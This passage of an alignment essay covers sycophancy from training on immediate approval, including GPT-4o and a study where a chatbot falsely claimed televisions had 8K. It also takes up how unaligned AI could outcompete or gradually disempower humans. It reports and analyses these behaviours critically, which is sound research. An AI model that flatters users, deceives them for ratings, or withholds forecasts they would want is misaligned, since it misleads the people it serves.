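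The research on judgement has a similar limit, because maintainers, safety researchers and METR's staff could all assess the AI's work soon after it was finished. The studies are therefore better evidence about goals that are hard to specify, such as finding a worthwhile question, than about goals that are slow to verify. An AI that designs useless tests today might well write a poor constitution, but even if every expert who read an AI-written constitution approved of it, their approval would be only an early check on how well it works.

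## What happens when AI is trained on immediate approval

Developers train AI on ratings that chatbot users give seconds after reading a reply, before they can know what its consequences will be. Experts approving a new constitution face the same problem, but the consequences of a chatbot's reply often appear within minutes or months, so researchers can compare them with what users thought at the time.

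Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they want to resign tomorrow and open a café. One reply praises their courage, and another asks how many months' rent they have saved. The user feels better after reading the first and picks it, before they can know whether the café will succeed. Developers collect many such choices and use them to train a preference model, which predicts the reply people will favour. The chatbot then writes new replies, the preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If people favour praise a little more often than they should, the chatbot learns to praise them, even if the developers didn't intend it.

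Immediate ratings work well enough when the user can judge the result right away, as with a joke or a recipe title, but they are less reliable when the value of a reply depends on what the user does next.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By that Sunday, staff could see something was wrong, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version.

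OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the users' reaction. The trial measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These mostly reflect the same kind of immediate approval that the new reward encouraged, so the trial was unlikely to expose the problem.

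OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up data. But the episode shows that a model can please users in testing and still behave in a way its developer finds unacceptable.

### Rating before and after the outcome

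*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of immediate ratings in a controlled setting. In its main task, a customer wants a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. A chatbot can see the features of three products, but the customer has to ask about them. The customer then buys one or leaves without buying.

A larger language model played the customers and supplied the ratings for training. In the ordinary version, it rated the chatbot before learning whether the product met the customer's needs. Liang and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), in which the model saw a simulated outcome before giving its rating.

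Each customer's decision received a score for how well it served them. Walking away scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price among suitable options divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable product scored 1. As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose while this score fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

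The theory behind this compares two averages over the possible states of the world, *s*:

- expected value when rating immediately = Σ b(s) × U(s)
- expected value in hindsight = Σ P(s) × U(s)

U(s) is the value of the outcome to the customer, b(s) is the probability the customer gives each state after the conversation, and P(s) is the probability a simulator assigns to it without having seen the conversation. Suppose a customer is about to buy the cheapest television and thinks there is a 50% chance that it has 8K. The purchase is worth 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't, so its expected value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. If the chatbot falsely assures the customer that the television has 8K, they might become 90% confident, which raises the expected value to 0.8. The chatbot has earned a better rating by changing the customer's beliefs. A simulator that gives the television a 10% chance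 of having 8K puts the expected value at −0.8, whatever the chatbot said.

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on 200 people across ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
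|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. The other chatbot's users did worse on average than if they had all walked away, which would have scored 0.

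The experiment was artificial. The researchers told participants what they needed and showed them answers that the chatbots had generated in advance. Both chatbots were also far weaker than today's leading models. The experiment shows that immediate ratings can train a model to mislead people, but we can't infer from it how often this happens in commercial products, whose developers also use other kinds of training.

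### Flattery about personal conflicts

People who ask for advice about a quarrel may never find out whether the advice was good. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who is to blame in a dispute. Readers had blamed the writer of every post, but on average the models told the writer they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

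Two experiments with 1,604 participants then measured the effect on users. In one, 804 people read about a dispute, imagined themselves as the person most readers had blamed, and saw either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the readers. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a flattering or non-flattering AI for eight rounds. On seven-point scales, flattery had these effects:

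| Measure | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality in both experiments. They also trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. The experiment with real conflicts replicated the other's result, with smaller effects. It's also harder to interpret, because nobody knows who was at fault in each participant's quarrel, and some people may have been right not to apologize. The researchers also measured what people intended to do, not whether they later made up with the other person.

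*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated system to look for similar problems in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. It searched for conversations that could lead someone to believe false things, or to make judgements or take actions that don't fit their own values. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorting the user's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But if a service had 800 million users who each held one conversation a week, even a rate of one in two thousand would mean 400,000 such conversations each week.

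Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Some users repeatedly asked the AI to write romantic messages, in conversations of 50 to more than 100 exchanges, and seemed to send them with few or no changes. Others asked it for permission to make basic decisions. Among the conversations users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average.

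This supports Cheng and colleagues' finding outside the laboratory, but the ratings come only from users who chose to give them, and the researchers mostly couldn't see what users did afterwards. In separate tests, they found that a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. So developers can't solve the problem just by replacing users' ratings with a preference model.

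### Tutors and later exams

Researchers can compare immediate and delayed results more clearly in education, because students get help during a course and take an exam weeks or months later. The trials below show whether the help students ask for or enjoy also teaches them something. They don't test the training process itself, because they didn't train AI on students' ratings.

The University of Maryland developed an AI assistant and asked the education researcher Jing Liu to study it before offering it to all 40,000 students. Liu randomly assigned 15 of 30 instructors to add it to their courses in autumn 2025 (Barshay 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues compared sections of the same course and found that access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move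 a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Across all the courses, the estimated fall was 0.29 standard deviations, but the evidence for it was weaker. Recorded participation in online coursework fell by 0.90 standard deviations.

About 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions. Only 11% involved practice or test preparation, and less than 1% were for feedback on the student's own work. The assistant may have reduced students' learning by giving them what they wanted, but these figures don't measure learning.

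*AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026) gives a strong reason to doubt this. Only about 15% of the students with access used the assistant, and about 40% of those used it for only one session. If the whole effect came from the students who used it, their grades would have had to fall by about 0.37 ÷ 0.15, or 2.5 standard deviations on average. That would take a student from the middle of the class almost to the bottom, which is hard to believe after one or two short conversations. Access might have affected courses in some other way, for instance if students took it as permission to use other AI tools. Or, with only 30 instructors, the two groups of instructors may have differed by chance.

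Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on the company's trial of teacher-led AI use in Sierra Leone, which covered 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes. Half of the classes used Gemini in about half of their lessons for eight weeks. The teacher introduced the topic, pairs of students worked through it with Gemini, and the class then discussed it. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2%. Test scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations compared with the other classes, with an uncertainty range of 0.03 to 0.49. Students who were already good at mathematics gained the most.

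The students also seem to have enjoyed it. Teachers reported that students rushed to class and asked for more time with Gemini. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports that the share of questions asking for a solution fell from 25% in the first week to 10% in the last. Immediate enjoyment can therefore accompany later learning, at least when a teacher has planned the lesson.

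In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) let instructors design AI tools for their own courses. Many built coaches that asked questions, practice tutors, or simulations in which an AI played a client. Scores on supervised exams rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the researchers compared classes and 0.32 when they compared students. Course evaluations didn't detectably improve, and the estimated effects were slightly negative, so a university that judged the tools by those evaluations would have seen no benefit. But in response to a survey question specifically about the AI, 16 times as many students said it had improved the course as said it had made it worse. The wording of a question can therefore affect students' answers as much as its timing does.

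Two school trials found smaller benefits. *One Click Away* reports a two-year experiment in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where access to Khan Academy with an AI tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) found that AI help after a mistake made students more likely to get their next attempt right, but the most encouraging gains on a delayed test were only marginally significant. A developer who optimized a tutor to help students get the next answer right would have overestimated how much they were learning.

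| Trial | How students used the AI | Effect on later results (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Optional assistant, mostly set to answer directly | −0.37 in sections of the same course |
| Google | Teacher-led work in pairs, with guiding questions | +0.26 |
| Li and colleagues | Tools designed by each instructor | +0.26 to +0.32 |
| *One Click Away* | AI tutor set to coach, in daily remedial lessons | +0.06 to +0.08 |

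The trials differ in student age, subject and test as well as in how students used the AI, so the table isn't enough to show that guiding questions caused the better results. But the results do count against any general claim that AI helps students now at the expense of what they learn.

### More use and less benefit

Companies can observe how much people use a product more easily than how much it benefits them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that tries to benefit its users but can observe only their behaviour. In the model, each user has an impulsive self, which makes some choices in the moment, and a reflective self, whose judgement determines whether the user is better off.

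A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the two can come apart. Suppose someone opens an app for one item that is worth 5 to them. Each further item costs them 1, because they would rather have spent the time on something else. After every item, the impulsive self goes on to another with probability *p*. Otherwise the reflective self closes the app. The average visit then lasts 1/(1 − p) items and is worth 5 − p/(1 − p):

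| Chance of continuing | Items per visit | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 80% | 5 | 1 |
| 90% | 10 | −4 |

If the company makes the app harder to put down, use rises while the value of each visit falls. Once the average visit passes six items, the user would be better off never opening the app. If they realize this on reflection, they may delete it. The company would see the customer's use grow steadily and then suddenly stop, as in the original model.

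More use can also be good for the user. If each extra item added 1 to the visit's value for the user instead of subtracting 1, a visit of five items would be worth 9. The company would see the same five items in either case, so it couldn't tell from use alone whether it was helping.

The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study lacked information rather than self-control, because the chatbot had told them something false. Someone who keeps scrolling at midnight, by contrast, may already know that they will be tired tomorrow.

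### Which wishes the AI is serving

An AI trained on approval might harm people for either of two reasons. It may be optimizing a proxy that its users would reject if they understood what it was doing. This is a failure of intent alignment, because the AI is pursuing a good rating instead of what its users want. Or it may be faithfully serving what users want now, even though they will be worse off later, in which case making the AI more obedient would not help.

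Liang and colleagues' experiment is the clearest evidence for a rejected proxy. The customers wanted 8K resolution before, during and after the conversation. The chatbot's claims made them happy for a few minutes, but left many of them wanting to return what they had bought. It clearly failed them, even without a theory of long-term preferences.

For OpenAI, the GPT-4o update was also a case of a rejected proxy, because the company's published rules for its models discourage flattery. It's less clear whether users would have agreed. Those in the early trial liked the model, and OpenAI reported no later survey of them.

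Cheng and colleagues' results fit either explanation. Someone who asks an AI about a quarrel may want an honest opinion and mistake flattery for one, or may simply want comfort and be glad to get it. Researchers could distinguish these cases by asking people beforehand whether they wanted candour or support, then later showing them what the other AI would have said. If people who had asked for candour then changed their rating, that would be evidence that their initial approval was a poor proxy for what they wanted.

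Sharma and colleagues found signs of both. Some users regretted sending messages the AI had written, and one cluster of comments included the phrase "it wasn't me". Others kept returning for instructions, and the researchers acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer." The Maryland students come closest to getting exactly what they asked for, because the assistant answered directly by default. But so few of them used it that the trial is weak evidence that this harmed them.

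In the model with two selves, whether an AI is aligned depends on which self counts as the principal. Christiano's standard of preferences-on-reflection makes the reflective self the principal, so an AI that exploited the impulsive self would not be intent-aligned. An AI that acted as a delegate, doing whatever people asked, might serve the impulsive self faithfully. But some people would still choose the flattering reply or the late night after thinking it over. An AI that gave them what they chose would be aligned by either standard, and any harm to their future would come from their own priorities.

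### Whether hindsight would help

Hindsight feedback is a promising alternative to immediate approval. It removes the reward for making people too hopeful, and in the shopping study it did so with almost no loss in immediate satisfaction. The improvement extended beyond shopping. The model trained with hindsight averaged 0.50 on a set of tests for made-up information, compared with 0.43 for the one trained on immediate ratings and 0.44 before either kind of training. Its sycophancy score, where lower is better, improved much less, from 0.685 to 0.667.

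The method depends on a simulator that predicts what will happen. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator can be inaccurate without giving the AI a reason to deceive it, since it never sees the conversation. But a mistaken simulator can still reward bad advice. Suppose it gives the cheapest television a 60% chance of having 8K when the television doesn't have it. By that estimate, buying it has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, against 0 for walking away. Training would favour whatever persuades the customer to buy, including a false assurance. In the shopping task, a table of features provided the answer. No such table exists for whether someone should resign and open a café, and simulating their next thirty years would raise all the difficulties of judging slow plans.

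People may also learn only part of what happened. In the study with human participants, those who bought nothing got no further information, so if a chatbot wrongly told them that none of the products was suitable, they could not find out that they had missed a good one. The researchers also trained a version with full information about the outcome, which avoids this problem, but in real life people rarely see what would have followed from the choice they didn't make.

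Hindsight helps least when the AI has changed how the user judges the outcome. Someone who talks to a flattering AI about a quarrel may become more certain that they were right. If the friendship ends, they may blame the friend and still give the AI a good rating a year later. Showing them a simulated outcome might not change their mind either. The friend doesn't get to rate the AI.

Developers could avoid simulation by waiting for real results. OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily, and a company that makes AI tutors could reward them for students' exam scores. But a student might exchange two hundred messages with a tutor before getting a grade, and it would be hard to tell which messages had helped. The model may also have changed by then. Google switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.0 Pro six weeks into the Sierra Leone trial,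 so the final test measured the combined effect of both models, one of which students no longer used.

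## Impatient principals and competition for long-run influence

Even an AI that got perfect feedback about the distant future would work for people who may not care much about it. Suppose the AI served long-term goals as well as short-term ones. Many people would still ask it to pursue short-term goals, and another AI that cared only about the future could gain influence at their expense.

Christiano lists this problem, which he calls "other preferences", among the ways the strategy-stealing assumption can fail. Suppose again that unaligned AI holds 1% of the world's resources and humans hold 99%. The AI spends everything on influencing the future, while humans spend only a tenth of their resources on it, or 9.9% of the world's total. The AI's share of influence over the future is then 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9%.

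Christiano's simplest answer is to count only the part of human preferences that concerns the long term. By that count, humans start with 9.9 units against the AI's 1, and can then copy its strategies. The AI gets a one-time advantage, but after that its share should hold steady. Humans presumably also enjoy the resources they spend on the present.

Wei Dai found this answer "too glib" because people who thought for longer might wish they had cared far more about the future. By that standard, even a one-time loss could deprive them of much of what the universe could have offered. Christiano agreed that people might neglect the long term and that AI would give them new ways to do so. He particularly worried that they would give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

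Humans lose more influence by giving resources to the AI than by using them up. If humans spent a tenth of their 9.9 units on holidays, the AI's share would rise from 9% to about 10%. If they gave the same amount to the AI, its share would rise to about 18%.

### When the advantage happens only once

A standard economic model of saving can test whether the advantage happens only once. In the model, everyone discounts the future at a constant rate. At 3% a year, for example, a benefit next year counts for about 3% less than the same benefit today. Everyone also has logarithmic utility, so doubling their spending adds the same satisfaction however much they already spend. Each person's best plan is then to spend a fraction of their wealth each year equal to their discount rate.

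Suppose the AI discounts the future at 1% and humans at 3%. These rates are only illustrative. If both earn a return of *r* on their investments, the AI's wealth grows at *r* − 1% and human wealth at *r* − 3%. The AI therefore gains on humans by 2% a year, whatever the return is. If it starts with 1% of the total, the ratio of its wealth to theirs after *t* years is

(1/99) × e^(0.02t)

After 100 years, the AI has about 7% of the total. It reaches half after ln(99)/0.02, or about 230 years, and keeps gaining after that. The humans' disadvantage is small, but unlike a one-time loss, it recurs every year.

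But in Christiano's example, humans set a tenth of their resources aside for the long term. Suppose they put that tenth in a fund that is as patient as the AI, and continue to discount at 3% with the rest:

| Years from the start | AI's share if all human wealth is impatient | AI's share if a tenth of human wealth is patient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 7% | 4% |
| 230 | 50% | 8% |
| 500 | More than 99% | 9% |

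With the fund, the AI's share never rises above the 9% that Christiano's reasoning implies. So he is right that the AI gains this advantage only once, if some humans are as patient as the AI and nobody takes their savings. In the very long run, the human share depends on how much the patient humans started with, and hardly at all on how patient the average person is.

Robert Becker showed in 1980 that under some conditions the most patient households eventually own all the wealth, because they consume less and invest more.

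The 230-year estimate depends on several assumptions. If both sides cared more about keeping their spending steady over time, the AI would gain more slowly. With a relative risk aversion of 2 instead of the 1 that logarithmic utility implies, it would take about 460 years to reach half. The AI would gain faster if it earned better returns than humans. The model has no taxes, theft or wages, and it assumes wealth always buys influence at the same rate.

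The harm from impatience also depends on how long the competition lasts. After ten years, the AI's share would have risen only from 1% to 1.2%. Faster economic growth wouldn't change this as long as both sides earned the same return. Ordinary impatience is therefore a serious problem mainly if people compete with unaligned AI for centuries. If a few dramatic events settle who controls the future within a decade, who wins them matters much more than impatience does.

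### What patient people can do with a small share

The same arithmetic can help a small group of humans who care about the future. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) studies funders of the same public good, such as medical research, who differ in how patient they are. In the simplest cases, the patient funders spend nothing early on and the impatient ones spend nothing later. This gives the impatient funders an advantage, because they can spend their money now and leave the patient funders to pay for the later years.

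Patience is especially valuable to someone with a small share of the money. As a patient funder's share of the total budget shrinks towards zero, the benefit of following their own schedule instead of a less patient one typically grows without limit. In an earlier version of the paper, Trammell considered whether some philanthropists should invest for centuries, until they own a substantial share of the world's wealth.

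However, Trammell's funders all care about the same good. Impatient humans could rely on a patient human foundation to fund that good in later years, but not on an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips.

People with different levels of patience can also make deals. In *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, Agranov, Kim and Yariv had people play repeated games in which they needed to coordinate. When players differed greatly in patience, the impatient ones often took the higher payoffs at first, and the patient ones got them from then on. Even small differences made it easier to coordinate. Humans and a patient AI could make a similar deal, in which humans lived in luxury for a century and the AI got everything afterwards. Both sides might be very satisfied with it, but people born after that century would have had no say.

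### Ways to keep the human share

As a remedy, Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that the state could tax AI, give everyone some of the money, require them to invest it, and let them withdraw only the interest each year. This would give people a lasting income without yearly redistribution by the state, but it wouldn't necessarily protect their share of total wealth. If investments return 5% a year and people spend all of the interest, their wealth stays the same, while the wealth of an AI that spends only 1% grows by 4% a year. An AI that started with 1% of total wealth would have half after about 115 years, which is half the time it would take if people spent 3%. To keep their share, people would have to spend as small a percentage of their wealth as the AI does.

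Taxing the AI's wealth at 2% a year would cancel its advantage in the model, if the government could find that wealth and collect the tax. But a tax on everyone who saves would also fall on patient humans, the only people in the model who can keep up with the AI. Rules that require charities to spend their money have a similar drawback. In 2021, two US senators proposed faster payouts from donor-advised funds, which are accounts where donors set money aside for charities to receive later. These funds held almost $150 billion. The wealth of a fund legally required to pay out 5% a year would halve every 17 years relative to that of a rival who spent 1%.

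People could also pool some of their resources in a common fund for the long-term future. In the model, a tenth would be enough to keep most of the influence with humans. It would be hard to protect the fund from each new generation that wanted to spend it, and to keep its purpose intact. Christiano pointed out in 2013 that a foundation has to keep hiring new staff, who gradually pull its values back towards those of the population they come from.

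Finally, laws could limit what wealth can buy. If every person had one vote on how to use other star systems, an AI with half of the world's wealth might have no say. But patient humans would have only one vote each. As Davidson points out, a small group can't copy a majority's strategy in a vote, and if it loses, it may lose everything it cared about.

### Whether competition selects for patience

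*Why might the future be good?* (Christiano, 2013) draws a much more optimistic conclusion from the same reasoning. Patient investors eventually accumulate more wealth. People who care about the future may have more children to influence it. And people who care how the government will look in a hundred years will use their political influence to shape that future government instead of trying to win today. Christiano concluded that natural selection favours patience, so in a thousand years the most influential people will be those who cared today about what happens then.

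This hasn't happened so far, and Christiano gave two explanations. Animals, including humans, rarely plan backwards from a distant goal and mostly follow drives that helped their ancestors multiply. They also can't reliably pass on their values, because children form their own. AI systems that could plan far ahead and build successors with the same values would remove both obstacles.

He also expected the values that survived to be fairly good. People seem to be less selfish when they think about the far future, and most of them want their views to improve with reflection. He guessed that if humanity bargained successfully over its long-term preferences, the result might be ten times worse by his own standards than a future shaped entirely by his values, but probably not a thousand times worse.

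But selection for patience would help a patient AI that wanted paperclips just as much as a patient philanthropist. Christiano's argument is reassuring only if enough of the patient agents have good values to begin with. In the comments, Wei Dai pointed out that it also relies on people soon building AI that has stable, altruistic values and is competitive enough to survive. Christiano put the probability that people would preserve their values through the transition to AI at between 50% and 90%. Wei Dai wasn't sure that AI with stable values would be efficient enough to survive competition with other designs. *Should we expect the future to be good* also casts doubt on the argument, and concludes that too many unknown factors will interact for anyone to put a precise probability on the future being good.

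Patience can also be a disadvantage. *Evolution of Impatience* (Levine, Modica and colleagues, 2015) reviews earlier research that mostly supports Christiano. For example, one line of work on investment found that selection favours patient people even over smart ones. But those results concern people making decisions on their own, and the paper studies what happens when other people can threaten them.

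In their game, a farmer grows wheat and a sheriff demands some of it. If the farmer refuses, the sheriff punishes them one period after the wheat was due. Suppose the farmer would lose 10 bushels to the punishment. To avoid it, a farmer who cares equally about both periods will hand over up to 10 bushels, while one who cares half as much about each period as about the one before will hand over at most 5. The sheriff can see how patient the farmer is and demands as much as the farmer will hand over, so patient farmers lose more.

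Impatient farmers also invest less in their crops, so they don't always do better overall. But under some conditions, the population settles into a stable mixture of patient and impatient farmers. The sheriffs evolve to be more patient, because patient sheriffs invest more in their ability to punish. In Levine and colleagues' example, this is the opposite of what would be best for society.

Human impatience might therefore give some protection against an AI's threats about the future, but only if the AI knew how little people cared about the future. It wouldn't protect them against a threat of immediate harm, and if nobody was threatening them, it would leave them poorer in the long run. Although the game gives good reason to doubt that selection always favours patience, it is a poor reason to want people to be impatient.

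### Whether values will stop mattering to competition

The deferral argument assumes that agents can gather resources first and pursue their goals later. If they can, competition should stop favouring some goals over others. An essay on the forum LessWrong calls this the decoupling of values and competition, and gives at least a 30% chance that it won't happen.

Its main reason is that waiting works only if your successors still want the same things. An AI that plans to use its resources for human benefit must check that every new version of itself still has this aim. An AI that would accept any powerful successor can skip these checks and expand faster. Competition could then favour agents that care less about preserving their values. In the savings model, checks that slowed an AI's growth by two percentage points a year would do as much damage as the difference in patience did.

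One commenter thought that checking a successor would take a tiny share of an advanced AI's resources. The AI could check many times over, and it would have good reason to, because a successor that turned against it would do enormous damage. It would also need to work out the method only once. The author replied that more powerful minds might be harder to check, so each generation of AI could face the problem again. Neither had evidence about how such AI would work, and the answer would depend on whether checking methods improved as quickly as the AI systems.

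More hopefully, the author thought that if values and competition stayed linked, a single fixed goal such as making paperclips would be less likely to take over, although values would also be harder to preserve. The future might instead belong to something more like an alien species that kept changing, which the author guessed would be about 10% as good as a future that humans controlled.

### Goals that never require spending

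The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined a harder case in a July 2025 talk about whether goodness can compete. He set aside the effort needed to make AI safe and asked whether good values could still be at a disadvantage because of what they require.

Two agents competing for influence might waste resources on weapons or on a race into space. Carlsmith thinks better technology could often help them agree to stop, because both would prefer not to waste the resources. An agent that wants paperclips would rather turn a galaxy into paperclips than burn it to win a race. But Carlsmith also imagines an agent that wants only to grow and consume, which he compares to a locust. It might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. A person who wanted to fill the galaxy with happy lives couldn't copy this strategy without destroying what they were competing for. They also couldn't persuade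 the locust-like agent to stop, since it wants to burn the galaxy.

In the savings model, such an agent never spends anything on enjoyment. Even very patient humans who spent only 1% of their wealth each year would fall behind it by 1% a year. If it started with 1% of total wealth, it would have half after about 460 years. Humans could postpone all their spending too, but if the competition never ended, they would never enjoy what they had saved.

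The danger depends partly on whether people can defend what they own. If the first to reach a star system can hold it with few resources, humans could stop expanding once everyone had claimed their share, and use what they had without losing any more. One commenter on the talk thought there was about an 80% chance that space favours defenders, because the great distances would force attackers to use far more resources. By that estimate, ignoring locust-like agents would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. But others pointed out that the most efficient structures in space might be easy targets, and that a weapon able to destroy whole regions of space would change the calculation. Carlsmith didn't claim to know whether defenders would have the advantage.

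Carlsmith admitted that it was a little unfair to choose the rival from among all possible value systems. Nobody has shown that anyone would build an agent with such a strange goal. A world of such agents also might not be completely worthless. They would need to be highly intelligent to build spaceships and defeat their rivals, and if such intelligence brings consciousness, some of what people value might survive. He still thought the result could be very bad.

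The obvious remedy is to prevent anyone from creating such agents, or to limit how fast anyone can expand. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require a good deal of this control. But enforcing it would take an authority that could watch everyone who might build a dangerous AI, and perhaps control who could reproduce or settle space. That authority could become a tyranny or stop society from learning, which Carlsmith also finds frightening. He gives no general rule for how much control would be right. A narrow ban on agents that value growth for its own sake would be less dangerous than a ban on competition, if anyone could identify those agents in advance.

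### Organizations that follow a measure

Christiano observed in 2013 that organizations that value expansion for its own sake expand aggressively, while others find it hard to expand without compromising their values. AI could strengthen this effect. He has worried that groups run on extended versions of short-term measures, such as total profit over fifty years, could outcompete groups whose aims nobody can measure. A company run this way might be far more patient than any of its owners and still not aim for anything they wanted from the future.

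In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues developed a broader version of this worry, which they call gradual disempowerment. They argue that humans could lose control without any single AI seizing it. Companies would replace human workers, and then human decision-makers, with AI. AI would produce more and more of the culture that shapes what people want. Governments would rely less on their citizens for taxes and labour, and let AI run more of the state. Each change would make the others easier. In the past, a culture that left its people unable to work would have weakened itself, but this would no longer be true if AI ran the economy.

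David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that even an AI perfectly aligned with you wouldn't protect you from this, because ordinary competition could still produce a race to the bottom. Suppose every company would prefer to keep human directors, but companies with AI directors make decisions faster and take customers from the rest. Each company's AI may be doing exactly what its owners ask, and the owners may still end up with an economy that none of them wanted.

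Davidson didn't find this convincing. If people lose their wages but still own the companies, the profits go to them. A small number of people would control the leading AI companies and governments, and honest AI advisers could warn them that they were about to lose power. He thought they would then probably agree to prevent it. Most citizens could still lose their influence, but to other humans. Davidson guessed that if developers solved the technical problem of alignment, all humans losing power would be about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

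Kulveit replied that owning something on paper isn't the same as controlling it. The British tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king has little say in how the government spends it. And if property rights depend on the state, people who live entirely on income from property need the state to keep protecting those rights. Another reader objected that British kings had not lost their power peacefully. Parliament defeated Charles I in a civil war and executed him, and later kings gave way partly because they knew the same could happen to them. If AI followed this pattern, some countries would lose power violently before others gave it up peacefully.

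In the same discussion, a defender of the paper pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada then had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. But the savings model assumes that everyone earns the same return. If ordinary savers earned two percentage points less than the AI, as well as being less patient, the AI would reach half of the total in about 115 years instead of 230.

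Davidson also wrote the best account of how impatience could make gradual disempowerment worse. People might start saying they don't care what happens in twenty years, to justify what they were already doing. Companies would sell them AI that flattered them and played down distant risks. A few people would still want the truth, but if they owned less than 1% of the world's wealth, even careful saving wouldn't preserve much of the future. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. He argued that developers would have to make AI honest about things people can check, and that this honesty might extend to things they can't. Employees of AI companies would also want honest AI for themselves. The research on flattery gives some reason to take the scenario seriously, though flattering replies about personal quarrels are only weak evidence that a society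 would ignore its own loss of power.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes gradual disempowerment for a different reason: the scenario includes forces that make the problem worse but hardly any that oppose it. People notice what is happening, form political movements, and sometimes reverse a trend. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison of technology to an open door, which people can decide not to walk through. Jedlička also expects that people's beliefs about AI will change what happens, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail.

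The same criticism applies to the savings model, in which humans do nothing while an AI acquires half of the world's wealth over 230 years. Real people would probably object long before then. But Jedlička doesn't show that they would succeed, or that they would be defending the distant future. A movement to protect jobs might win higher payments for people alive today by selling off what their descendants would have owned. He also expects that fear of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict before the AI arrives, which might leave people less able to make long-term plans.

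### Whether the principal or the AI is at fault

One way to judge whether an AI has failed its principals is to ask what they would have done with an honest forecast and equally good help for every goal. Suppose a family spends 3% of its wealth each year while a patient AI spends 1%. Relative to the patient AI's wealth, the family's halves about every 35 years. The family's own AI shows them this clearly and offers to invest more for them, but they think it over and choose to keep spending. The family is then responsible for the loss. Their AI is intent-aligned even by the standard of preferences-on-reflection, and it hasn't favoured their short-term goals.

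If the family would have saved more after seeing the forecast, and the AI withheld it because they preferred cheerful news, the AI is at fault. An AI that invested well over a year and badly over a century would also fail the family, but through a lack of skill. The family could also be under pressure from rivals, like the executive in the two-goal model who had to keep investing in profit. The family might then need a law or a treaty to act on its own preferences.

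An experiment could partly separate these explanations. Researchers could give people control of a simulated fortune over several generations, offer everyone the same returns, and show only some of them an accurate forecast of their relative wealth. If the forecast made people save much more, ignorance would explain part of the loss, and an AI could reduce it by warning them. If the forecast made no difference, people's own priorities would be the more likely cause.

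An AI acting as a trustee might save more than its principals asked, but it would take control of their resources away from them. It could instead suggest a plan that saves more by default and let them change it. But this protects their grandchildren only if the principals keep the plan, because the grandchildren have no AI representing them when their grandparents decide.
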